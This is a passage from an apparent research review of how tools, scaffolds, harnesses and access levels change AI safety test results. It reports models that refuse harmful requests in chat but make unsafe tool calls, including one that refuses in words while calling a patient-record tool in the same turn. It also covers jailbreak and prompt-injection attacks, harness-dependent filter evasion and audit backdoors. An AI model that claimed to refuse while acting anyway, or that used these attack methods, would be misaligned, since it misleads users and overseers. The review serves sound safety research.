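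Gupta and colleagues call their main measure conditioned divergence. Let R be the set of harmful requests that a model refused in chat. For a tool version m (ordinary or high-pressure),

conditioned divergence(m) = (number of requests in R whose version m led to an unsafe call) / (number of requests in R).

Qwen3-14B had the largest gap. In chat it refused 75.3% of the 384 harmful requests, or about 289. When the same requests came with tools and ordinary wording, it made an unsafe call on 51.9% of those 289, or about 150. The measure leaves out the roughly 95 requests that Qwen did not refuse in chat, because an unsafe call on one of those would not show that a refusal had failed to carry over.

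Qwen made unsafe calls for 54.4% of all 384 requests, or about 209. Subtracting the 150 for requests it had refused in chat leaves 59 unsafe calls among the 95 requests it had not refused, or 62%. The last column of the table below gives the results of the same calculation for the other models.

| Model | Refusals in chat | Unsafe calls after a chat refusal | Unsafe calls where chat brought no refusal |
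|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that a model's refusal rate in chat is a poor guide to how safely it acts. The table supports this for comparisons between models. Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, yet Qwen's divergence was more than twice as high. Within each model, though, requests refused in chat led to fewer unsafe calls as an agent than the rest did, by a wide margin for Llama and a narrow one for Qwen.

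A model can also have low divergence because it seldom uses tools. Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It called a tool for 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so its low divergence partly reflects a lack of usefulness.

Jailbreak-style pressure raised divergence for only two of the five models, from 52% to 66% for Qwen and from 29% to 35% for Mistral. Safety reminders in the system prompt had a larger effect. Compared with a neutral prompt, they cut divergence from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 37% to 11% for Llama. They also cut Qwen's divergence from 63%, but only to 39%.

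Sometimes the refusal and the unsafe call came in the same turn. A user asked Gemma to "quietly" fetch a patient's full record without an access request. Gemma refused, explained that this would breach the patient's privacy and asked for a patient number. In the same turn it called the record tool with a made-up number, 12345, and set the option for protected health information. Because the tools were imaginary, the experiment can't show whether this call would have fetched a stranger's record or nothing at all in a real hospital. The pattern is not limited to Gemma. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), which tested seven open-weight models, found a written refusal alongside 33.6% of the harmful tool calls that the models let through.

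### Does the new wording explain the gap?

Adding tools usually means rewriting the request, because a user who has tools asks for different things. Kumar and colleagues, for example, added email addresses and websites to their tasks. In the triples by Gupta and colleagues, the chat prompts never mention tools, while the tool prompts name particular ones. A request such as "Use the patient record tool to retrieve this file" resembles the routine work developers train agents to do, so a model might comply more readily for that reason alone. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of the tools from that of the wording.

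The GAP benchmark offers a partial check because half of its prompts name the tools and half only describe what the user wants. Naming the tools made a statistically significant difference for only one of the six models, GPT-5.2, at 10 points. This suggests that tool names are not the main cause, but the comparison does not test the other differences in wording between a chat request and a request to an agent.

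*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B on identical prompts with and without a money-transfer tool, across 1,500 runs. The rules of the simulated bank limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums. With the tool, Llama broke the rules on 63% of plain requests, and on 85% when the request presented the transfer as an internal adjustment. In one example, a model without the tool declined to move $2,000 because of the limit, but with the tool it sent $1,000 twice.

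The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the chatbot had no transfer tool and so was certain to score zero on forbidden transfers. A fairer baseline is how often the chatbot recommended breaking the rules. Llama never did, but Mistral did in up to 18% of runs for some kinds of request. This contradicts the abstract's claim that both models complied perfectly in chat. The study also covers only one task and two fairly old models.

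Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, gave Llama 3.1 8B identically worded harmful requests as a chatbot and as an agent. The agent version added a description of the agent's role, instructions for calling tools, and the tool specifications. The model refused 58% of the requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, split the change into steps. They took harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public benchmark for agents, and left the text of each request alone. What changed was the system prompt, the tools on display and a closing sentence about how to respond. Eight open models faced the requests in five conditions:

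1. an ordinary chatbot, told to answer in prose;
2. a chatbot whose system prompt described it as an autonomous agent with tools, though it had none;
3. a model that could see the tools but still had instructions to answer in prose;
4. the same as the third, but with a system prompt that also told the model to use its tools;
5. a model that could see the tools and had instructions to carry out the request with them.

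The agent-style system prompt alone made little difference. Showing the tools lowered the refusal rate in all eight models, even though the closing sentence still asked for prose, and telling the models to act lowered it further. Models with similar refusal rates in chat differed widely once they could act. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 94% in ordinary chat to 55% in the third condition and 10% in the fifth. Qwen3-32B's fell from 97% to 81% and then 30%, while Gemma 4 12B's fell only from 94% to 87% and then 78%.

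These results show that, at least for these models, rewording the requests cannot be the whole explanation. But AgentHarm's requests are tasks for an agent, so a chatbot without tools may decline them for reasons unrelated to safety. According to the study's own breakdown, the models in ordinary chat also refused 30% to 82% of the *harmless* requests. Gemma 4 12B had the highest rate, and in most of those refusals it mentioned that it lacked the tools. For the harmful requests, refusals that cited only missing tools made up at most about 5% of answers. However, Llama mostly gave no reason for refusing, so it is unclear how many of its refusals were about safety. Some of the fall in refusals may have happened because the models no longer lacked the tools for the tasks.

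The scoring also differed between conditions. A judge model graded the chat answers, while for the tool conditions the researchers looked for a call to the function that would carry out the request. A second judge regraded samples of the chat answers and agreed with the first on 68% to 95% of them, depending on the model.

Two studies tested Llama 3.1 8B with different requests and scoring, and their results show how much such choices matter. In chat, the model refused 58% of harmful requests in Pan and colleagues' study and 94% in Rodríguez and colleagues' study. Both studies found that it refused almost nothing as an agent. The direction of the effect is consistent, but nobody could use one study's results to predict from the other's chat score how the model will behave with tools.

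All three experiments that kept the wording unchanged measured the effect of moving from chat to tools on open models. The leading closed models were tested only in BrowserART, which used models that are now old, and in the GAP benchmark, which has no chat condition. Developers that include tool calls in safety training may have already removed much of the difference in safety between chat and tool use. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues thought such training explained why dummy tools had so little effect on the models they tested. The scaffold, or software around a model, also does not always weaken its safety, and one experiment that varied it found only small effects on average.

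### What changes inside the model

Open weights let researchers look inside a model as well as test it. Each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a direction in the space of activations, and a new request can be scored by how far it lies along that direction. Work from 2024 found that changing this score could switch refusals on and off in chat models, so Gupta and colleagues asked whether the same "refusal direction" also governs tool calls.

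The score was lower with tools than without them in four of the five models, all except Llama. In all five, a low score predicted an unsafe call. When one run with an unsafe call and one without were chosen at random, the unsafe run had the lower score between 76% and 86% of the time.

To test whether the weaker signal causes the unsafe calls, Gupta and colleagues also reset the score in each tool run to its value from the matching chat run. If the weaker signal were the whole explanation, most of the unsafe calls should have disappeared. In Gemma 90% disappeared, but in the other four models only 13% to 34% did. When an unsafe call disappeared, the model usually made no call at all rather than a safer one; this was true of nearly all such runs in Gemma and most in the other models. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The direction seems to affect whether a model acts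 much more than how safely it acts.

The strongest push along the refusal direction that left Qwen's output coherent cut unsafe calls from 54% to 24% of harmful requests, but it also cut tool use on harmless requests from 66% to 48%, which limits its use as a safeguard. There are also reasons to be cautious about the measurements. Removing the direction made Qwen and Gemma refuse more in chat, the opposite of what would be expected from a refusal signal. Llama's rate of unsafe calls before any intervention is 29% in the main results but between 45% and 61% in the intervention tests, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

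Pan and colleagues traced much of the effect to the format of the tool descriptions that agents read. These are usually in JSON, a data format full of brackets and labelled fields. They measured how well the refusal direction from chat separated harmful requests from harmless ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.93 in chat and 0.74 with the JSON tool descriptions. Rewriting the descriptions as plain text raised the score to 0.89, while keeping the JSON but replacing its meaningful words with nonsense gave 0.78. Length was not the cause, since a chat input padded to the length of the agent's input scored 0.92. Qwen and Mistral models gave similar results.

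Pan and colleagues suggest this may happen because training in tool use repeatedly pairs this format with taking action, until the format itself prompts the model to act. They used the finding to build a defence in which the model first judges the request with the tools described in plain text, and receives the usual JSON only if it finds the request safe. This raised refusals of harmful requests from 24% to 71%, averaged over four models. A red team would thus get very different results from two agents with the same model and tools, depending on how the scaffold presents the tools.

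Rodríguez and colleagues asked whether tools stop a model from recognizing that a request is harmful. They found that information about harm remained in the models, since a direction computed from chat still separated harmful from harmless requests in the tool runs, with scores between 0.76 and 0.91 on the same scale. In chat, most of the models refused even the harmful requests with the lowest harm scores. With tools, however, the same models tended to comply until the harm score passed a much higher threshold.

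Gupta and colleagues give a somewhat different account, emphasising that tools weaken the signal. Rodríguez and colleagues also saw activations shift along the harm direction, but they found shifts of similar size along random directions, so they do not think the weakening is specific to harm. The two groups used different models and chose the direction in different ways, but they agree that a weaker signal cannot explain the whole gap. Neither group explains at what stage of training the gap arises. Rodríguez and colleagues add that their internal findings do not transfer straightforwardly to GPT-OSS-20B, which routes each input through only some of its parts.

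A model's refusals also seem easier to break when it has tools. Rodríguez and colleagues took requests that a model had refused both in chat and with tools, then ran an automated attack with the same search budget in each setting. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the attack broke every refusal with tools and none in chat. The exact rates mean little because there were only 8 to 12 requests per model and the attack aimed for a different output in each setting, but refusals broke more often with tools in all seven models.

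*Before Retrieval Begins* reports mixed results on whether more refusal training on text fixes the problem, which may come from training only on text. The additional training reduced harmful tool calls in three combinations of model and training recipe without ruining harmless tool use, but the other runs were inconclusive.

### Goals reached only in the agent

All of these studies tested whether a model refuses a harmful request. *Mind the Gap* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which is not the GAP benchmark paper, tested whether an attacker who keeps trying can reach different goals in an agent than in a chatbot. The researchers used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with its reasoning effort set to low. They started with 50 harmful goals from a standard list and kept the 38 that the model refused when asked directly. A second AI model then wrote jailbreaks and revised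 them after each failure, for up to four rounds. It reached 15 of the 38 goals (39%). Most of the successful jailbreaks relied on role play, and the rest appealed to authority.

For the agent, the researchers built a sales analyst for an online shop out of six cooperating agents with a code interpreter, web search and a document store. They ran it on four ordinary questions and recorded its 29 calls to the model, with the full input to each. These recordings gave them 29 contexts in which to insert attacks. The experiment therefore tested whether the model would produce harmful output in the middle of an agent's work, but not whether the finished system would go on to do any damage.

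The 15 jailbreaks that had worked on the bare model worked less reliably on the agent. On average, they succeeded 57% of the time when inserted as user messages and 40% when inserted as tool outputs. Wicaksono and colleagues infer that some weaknesses of the bare model do not carry over to the agent. But successful agent-level attacks also became 50% to 80% less effective when the researchers reused them in exactly the same contexts, so the 43% failure rate for user messages does not show that the agent offers any protection.

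Wicaksono and colleagues also took 15 of the 23 goals that the attacker had failed to achieve in chat and tried them again in the agent contexts, where some of the attacks succeeded. They call these vulnerabilities "agentic-only".

However, the attacker had only 4 rounds per goal in chat, compared with 145 in the agent (5 rounds in each of 29 contexts). Suppose each try independently has a 3% chance of success in either setting. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11%, in 4 tries and 1 − 0.97¹⁴⁵, or about 99%, in 145 tries. A goal could therefore fail in chat and succeed somewhere in the agent even if each try was no more likely to succeed in the agent. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same problem of unequal tries in comparisons of jailbreaks. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with tools, likewise found that the chance of at least one failure rose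 with repeated runs for every model it tested.

The extra contexts cannot explain everything, because the study also gives success rates within single contexts, where the attacker had 5 rounds rather than 145. For goals that had all failed in chat, these rates averaged 46% where the context ended in a tool call and 37% elsewhere. Five more rounds in chat might have done about as well. Reaching 15 of 38 goals in four rounds corresponds to a chance of about 12% per round, if all goals are equally hard and the rounds are independent. At that rate, five fresh rounds in chat would reach about 47% of goals. The goals that had already failed were probably harder than average, so the real figure for chat would be lower, and the agent may well have helped the attacker. The rounds are not independent either, since each attack builds on the last. The experiment needs a control in which the attacker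 gets 145 rounds in chat against the same 15 goals.

The 9-point difference between contexts that end in a tool call and those that do not is stronger evidence, because the attacker had five rounds in both. Context length does not seem to explain the difference, since success rates showed no clear relation to the number of tokens. Still, all 29 contexts come from one imaginary sales analyst, so the difference may reflect what that agent was doing when it used its tools.

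Other attacks, such as indirect prompt injection, need an agent by their nature and have no counterpart in a plain chat window. In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers and classed about half of the attacks as native to agents. About two in five either carry over unchanged from the bare model or grow stronger in an agent. These are shares of published attacks, and the agent-native share may be inflated because researchers have an incentive to publish new kinds. By contrast, a user can pursue the goals that Wicaksono and colleagues used in either setting, so a claim that they can be achieved only in an agent depends on how hard someone tried in chat.

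## Experiments that change the software around a model

A scaffold can affect a model's answers without giving it new ways to act, such as by splitting a question into parts or asking for a second opinion. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much this changes scores on safety benchmarks, using the same questions for six models that were current in February 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2.

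### Direct calls against three scaffolds

The 2,617 questions came from four sources:

- BBQ, 800 multiple-choice questions about social bias;
- TruthfulQA, 817 multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions;
- 500 multiple-choice questions on sycophancy, in which a user with stated views asks for the model's opinion;
- XSTest and OR-Bench, 500 requests that test whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers those that only look dangerous.

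Each model was tested on each question in four setups. In the baseline, the model answered the question in a single direct call. In the ReAct scaffold, the model could alternate between reasoning and using tools, but its only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the question itself. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model checked the first copy's answer for bias, flattery and error, and the first copy could revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model split the question into sub-questions, answered each in a separate call, and combined the results in a final call.

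Gringras pre-registered the study by publicly filing his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. He excluded empty responses, a batch from the wrong Gemini model and a few other faulty records, which left 60,112 scored evaluations.

With direct calls, 75.9% of answers counted as safe, compared with 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences within 2 percentage points as negligible, and both scaffolds met that criterion. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 points, to 68.6%.

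He also expresses the drop as a number needed to harm. In medicine, this is how many patients must take a drug for one more of them to suffer a given harm. Here it is how many questions must go through the scaffold, instead of straight to the model, to produce one more unsafe answer:

number needed to harm = 1 / 0.073 ≈ 14.

The number needed to harm depends heavily on the mix of questions. It was 5 for TruthfulQA and 12 for BBQ, which together supplied more than 60% of the questions. Map-reduce made almost no difference on average on the sycophancy questions, and it raised the score by 8.4 points on XSTest and OR-Bench. If the four sources had equal weight, the overall drop would be about 4.7 points and the number needed to harm would be about 21. An "unsafe" answer may also be mild, since on TruthfulQA it can mean repeating a popular myth.

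### How map-reduce changes the question

Most of the questions are multiple choice, and the map-reduce scaffold loses the answer choices during processing. For example, a passage might describe a young man and an old man who both asked for help with a phone app, followed by the question of which man is bad with technology. The options are the young man, the old man and "cannot be determined". The last is correct because the passage doesn't give enough information to choose either man.

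1. The first call receives the passage, the question and the options, and writes sub-questions. One might be "Which man is more likely to struggle with technology?"
2. A worker, which is a fresh call to the same model, receives that sub-question alone.
3. With no "cannot be determined" in front of it, the worker may well name the old man.
4. The final call sees the original question and all three options again, together with the worker's answer, and chooses.

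DeepSeek's rate of biased choices on ambiguous BBQ questions rose from 2.7% with direct calls to 28.9% with map-reduce. The correct option is still available at the last step, but by then the model is working from a stereotyped answer.

To find where the answer options were lost, Gringras recorded the inputs to every call in 150 map-reduce runs. Option markers, such as a letter in brackets, appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the first call (some questions had no options) but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. He then attached the options to every worker's prompt and tested this version on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Opus answered 189 of them safely when called directly, 157 with the original map-reduce, and 186 with the options restored, which recovered 91% of the loss. The recovery was 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and zero for Llama.

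The repair also included an instruction for workers to consider the options, which may account for some of the recovery. Longer reasoning does not seem to have caused the drop. When Gringras asked five models to reason at length without splitting the question, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points.

However, losing the options is probably not harmful in itself. In a separate experiment, five models answered matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and their open-ended answers scored higher, by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, since a program checked the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge graded the open-ended ones. Every call in that experiment received the full question, whereas a map-reduce worker may be missing part of the passage as well as the options. The results of a small pilot are consistent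 with this. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 28 points with Gringras's map-reduce scaffold but only 4 with a version built in LangChain, a popular framework, in which workers saw the original question.

A red team testing a product that delegates work in this way should therefore read the input to each internal call. A team that read only the final output could conclude that the model had become more biased, even though a developer might fix much of the problem by passing the whole question to each call.

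### Opposite movements behind an average

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average by less than half a point. The table gives the share of answers that resisted the user's stated view. It omits Gemini because of the faulty batch.

| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
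| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

Opus's loss of almost 17 points and Llama's gain nearly cancel in the bottom row. A firm that read only that row would wrongly conclude that the scaffold was harmless to a product running on Opus.

Gringras looked for a reason in the sub-questions and found that some repeated the user's politics, values or opinions, from which the worker could tell what the user would like to hear. This happened for 50% of the questions with Opus and 26% with Llama. Opus resisted the user's view in 19% of the cases where these details were passed on and 46% of the cases where they weren't. He found the pattern after the fact, and the two groups of questions may have differed in other ways, so he treats it as a possible explanation.

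The critic's average effect was small, but two of its individual effects were large. It raised TruthfulQA scores by 4.1 points and cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions where the passage contains the answer. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only how strongly the instructions warned about bias. The mildest wording moved each model's BBQ score by less than 4 points, while the strongest lowered it in all six, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. Under the strongest wording, the models more often answered "cannot be determined" to questions the passage answered. The critic's effect evidently depends more on the wording of its prompt than on the extra calls.

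An improved score can hide a failure that matters to a red team. In the XSTest and OR-Bench set, 375 of the 500 requests are harmless and 125 are dangerous, so a scaffold that makes a model refuse fewer requests of both kinds tends to raise the total score. Map-reduce cut GPT-5.2's refusals of harmless requests from 57% to 37%, but it also cut Llama's refusals of dangerous requests from 94% to 83%.

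Gringras reports that the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the scaffold only 0.5%. The gap is partly due to the benchmarks he chose, on which scores for direct calls ranged from 34% to 91%. The 0.5% is also an average over models, so it is a poor guide to how a scaffold will affect any one of them.

He reports many limitations. The scaffolds are simple defaults with their own internal prompts, so he cannot separate the effect of their design from the effect of those prompts. The ReAct agent had no outside tools, which makes it closer to a model told to think aloud than to a commercial agent. He departed from the registered plan in several places, and added the sycophancy questions through an addendum after realising that the original set did not test a safety property. He also built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models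 under test. Leaving Opus out shrinks the map-reduce drop to 5.6 points. Four of his five exploratory findings would have come out differently if he had detected refusals by keyword instead of using an AI judge. The benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal, but not hacking, weapons or deception.

### Answers and actions

The near-zero results for two scaffolds are consistent with the gaps of 50 points or more that other researchers found after giving models tools, because the experiments measured different things. Gringras scored answers to benchmark questions, while Gupta and colleagues and the GAP benchmark scored tool calls. None of Gringras's scaffolds let a model send a patient's record anywhere. A model that answers a bias question correctly through three layers of software might still move money when it has a tool for that, and his experiment could not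 have shown it.

Researchers who both score actions and vary the harness find larger differences. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness, and found that a single model's attack success rate could differ more than fourfold between harnesses. GLM-5.2 was the safest model on the Nanobot harness, while MiniMax M3 was the safest on OpenClaw and Hermes. On every harness, attacks that targeted its configuration succeeded most often. Agents frequently finished the user's task while also doing what the attacker wanted, so a user who checked only the result might not notice the attack.

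The harnesses people use may differ in their tools, kinds of memory and default permissions as well as the order of their prompts, and a comparison between them changes all of these at once. *HarnessSafe* (2026) ran its 328 cases under the most permissive settings that each harness supports for unattended use, so a company with stricter settings could see fewer successful attacks. When a harness lacked the feature that a case was meant to attack, the benchmark left the case unscored instead of counting it as safe. That is fair for comparing harnesses' defences, but a firm choosing a product might reasonably regard a missing feature as protection.

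The harness may matter more as models improve. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, found that whether a model caused harm on a task depended on the harness more often for stronger models than for weaker ones. If that holds generally, a safety result from one harness will become less useful for predicting results under others.

### What a capability test can find

When testers are trying to elicit the most a model can do, a poor scaffold can make a dangerous model look harmless. Gringras notes that Anthropic, and later OpenAI and Google DeepMind, began using scaffolds in their tests for dangerous capabilities, although the safety benchmarks in their published model reports still rely on direct calls to the model.

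The clearest recent measure of how much a test can miss comes from ARC-AGI-3, a harmless set of small games with no stated rules, in which an AI must discover the goal by acting. ARC Prize, which runs the test, lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 (*Results*). The model reached that score only with a special setup (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

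The two setups differ in what information they preserve for the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers the model's predecessor, explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains usable. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one. At its "low" reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The adapted harness was also cheaper to run, at about $19,000 against $26,000, which would matter to an attacker with a limited budget.

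If ARC-AGI-3 had been a test of hacking, and a developer had promised not to release any model that scored above 80%, GPT-6.2 Astra would have been cleared for release on the standard harness but not on the adapted one. Both scores are valid. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and reports the adapted one to show what a model achieves with its maker's own features. The common interface is fairer for ranking models, but the higher score is the relevant one for estimating what an attacker could do with a particular model, as long as attackers can get the same features.

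Developers' incentives may differ between the two kinds of test. Before GPT-6, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored just 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 setup because that setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI investigated the cause and published *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. A developer has much less reason to investigate a low score on a test of weapons knowledge, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for outside testers.

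Safety evaluators have to choose a harness too. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, an open-source framework for testing models. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran several models on 570 cases for tool-using agents, once in Inspect and once in a harness associated with each model's family. Models did not always do better in their family's harness. DeepSeek's model did 4.4 points better there than in Inspect, but GLM did 6.8 points worse. The average differences for Claude, GPT and Qwen could have been due to chance.

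As with sycophancy, the averages don't show how often results differ on individual cases. Qwen solved 75 of the 570 cases only in its own harness and 59 only in Inspect. A case counted as solved if at least two of three runs succeeded. An evaluator who used only Inspect would have missed the first 75, or 13% of the total. Some of this disagreement is random, since two batches of runs in the same harness would not agree perfectly either. When testing for a dangerous capability, the cautious approach is to try several harnesses, count a task as within reach if the model completes it reliably in any of them, and report the number of attempts.

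*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), by contrast, concludes that the choice of harness affects how many tokens an agent uses more than how well it performs. It cites the benchmark *Agents' Last Exam*, where scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses running the same model and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the gap between best and worst tends to widen as more candidates are tested. Still, the result fits the modest averages for DeepSeek and GLM much better than it fits the 30-point gap on ARC-AGI-3.

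The difference probably depends on whether a harness lacks something the task requires. Most commercial coding harnesses let an agent keep its working history and run commands, so swapping one for another may change little. The standard ARC harness, by contrast, discarded reasoning that a long game needs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* also cites a case in which better context management nearly doubled the score of a small model limited to 20,000 tokens of context. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 combinations of model and harness and found that the best harness for a model changed with the task. It ran each task only once per combination and did not match tools or budgets, so it cannot identify which part of a harness was responsible.

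### The red team's own software

Automated red teams also run on scaffolds, or harnesses. Lasso Security, a cybersecurity firm, kept the target applications fixed and changed the attacking agent's harness. TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model in AI security* (2026) describes the experiment and quotes Michael Sromin, an engineer at the firm. Five models acted as attackers in two harnesses, the open-source deepagents and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. Each pairing of model and harness attempted each of 20 missions five times, for 1,000 attacks in all. The missions included extracting an application's system prompt and obtaining confidential data. The attackers were instructed to use only one tool, which sent messages to the target.

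*AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports that two harnesses, deepagents and the Claude SDK, performed almost identically when averaged over all five models. Claude Sonnet 5 did about equally well in both. DeepSeek's totals were also similar, but it was better at extracting system prompts in one harness and at eliciting harmful content in the other. Kimi K2.6 won 22 times in deepagents and once in the Claude SDK.

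Kimi's results collapsed in the Claude SDK because of a compatibility fault. The SDK is built for Anthropic's own models, and the software that translated its requests for Kimi kept breaking the exchange. Kimi averaged 1.0 turns per attack in the SDK, compared with 14.3 in deepagents. The collapse therefore shows little about the merits of either harness. But a red team that had tested Kimi only in the SDK would have reported that its attacks almost never succeeded, and might have credited the target's defences.

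The harness also affected how often a content filter blocked requests to the attacking model, so testing the filter with one harness would have misjudged it for the other. On four missions that included extracting a patient's social security number, the filter blocked about 20 of GPT-5.4's attacks from deepagents. It blocked none on the same missions from the Claude SDK, which formats its requests differently.

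Lasso also found that attacking agents often misjudge their own success. They claimed 303 successes, of which 155 were false, and missed 30 real ones. Sromin told TechTalks that the agents' own grading would have given a success rate of about 42%, when the true rate was 25%. He recommends planting a secret string in the target and checking whether it appears in the output, which requires no judge.

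Lasso is a vendor with a commercial interest in more elaborate red teaming, and it ran only about 100 attacks per pairing. If the true success rate is 25%, two batches of 100 independent attacks can differ by 12 points by chance. The gap between Kimi's 22 wins and 1 is well beyond that, but smaller differences between the harnesses may be noise. The single-tool design also leaves out most of what a harness does for an agent, and Lasso plans a study in which the attackers can use everything their harness provides.

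## Tests that vary access to weights and to other models

A tester can keep the model and its software the same and vary only her access to the model. More access usually reveals more failures, although the attackers she has in mind won't be able to trigger some of them.

### What each kind of access makes testable

The table lists five kinds of access, roughly from least to most. An API lets other software send requests to a model, and fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples.

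| Access | What the tester can do | What she can test |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Type requests into the finished product | Failures that any user could cause, with the provider's filters and limits in place |
| API | Send thousands of automated requests and write the system prompt | How often an attack works, and attacks that need an automated search |
| API with fine-tuning | Train a copy on her own examples while the provider keeps the weights | Whether a little training removes the refusals, and whether the provider notices |
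| Version without refusal training | Ask for harmful work and get the model's best attempt | What the model could do for someone who got past its refusals |
| Full weights | Read and alter the model's inner workings, and retrain it in any way | Failures that ordinary prompts rarely trigger, and abilities an attacker could add |

A tester with the full weights still cannot do everything that testers with other kinds of access can. A downloaded model comes without the provider's filters or the staff who ban users, so she cannot test those. Testing a version without refusal training does not show how well the refusals work.

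Auditors often use a coarser scale: black-box access shows them only a model's outputs, white-box access lets them see and change everything inside it, and grey-box access covers the cases in between. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class access to a version without refusal training as black-box, even though using that version removes the main obstacle to measuring what a model can do. Their grey-box category includes fine-tuning on the tester's own data and seeing the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Those probabilities help testers detect rare failures. If a model begins its answer with a certain harmful sentence once in 10,000 tries, a tester who sees only text may need tens of thousands of requests to notice, while one who sees the probabilities can calculate the rate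 directly.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only send requests to a model will miss too much. She cannot try every possible input, so she has to guess which ones matter. If someone planted a backdoor during training that makes the model misbehave when the input contains a secret phrase, she is unlikely to type that phrase by chance.

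An auditor who has a model's weights can use gradients to find attacks instead of guessing. A gradient shows how a small change to the model's internal representation of an input would affect the chance of a chosen answer. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so text requires some extra steps, but a program can still use gradients to search for an input that makes the model comply. The result is often a string of gibberish that no human tester would think of. Such strings can also work on models whose weights are secret. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this kind of search on an open model and reusing the result. They therefore recommend white-box audits even for models that the public can reach only through a hosted service.

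They also warn that a developer who knows an auditor's questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. Suppose an auditor wants to know if a model flatters users by echoing their politics. With black-box access, she can collect examples and look for flattery. With white-box access, she can also check whether a classifier can tell conservative users from liberal ones using the model's activations. If it can't, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. A poor classifier may miss information that is there, though, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

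*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for auditing an AI by querying it, known as black-box access. Querying shows how the AI behaves in practice, works regardless of its internals, and carries less risk than stronger forms of access. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more, which is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position. But the results apply only to the version tested, so a black-box audit of an open-weight model shows how it behaves before anyone alters it.

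### The access that outside evaluators get

When Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024, the publicly known outside audits of the leading closed models had involved only queries and limited documentation. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues found some improvement, such as access to models' written reasoning, but also found that access was inconsistent and that evaluations lasted days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had no more than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

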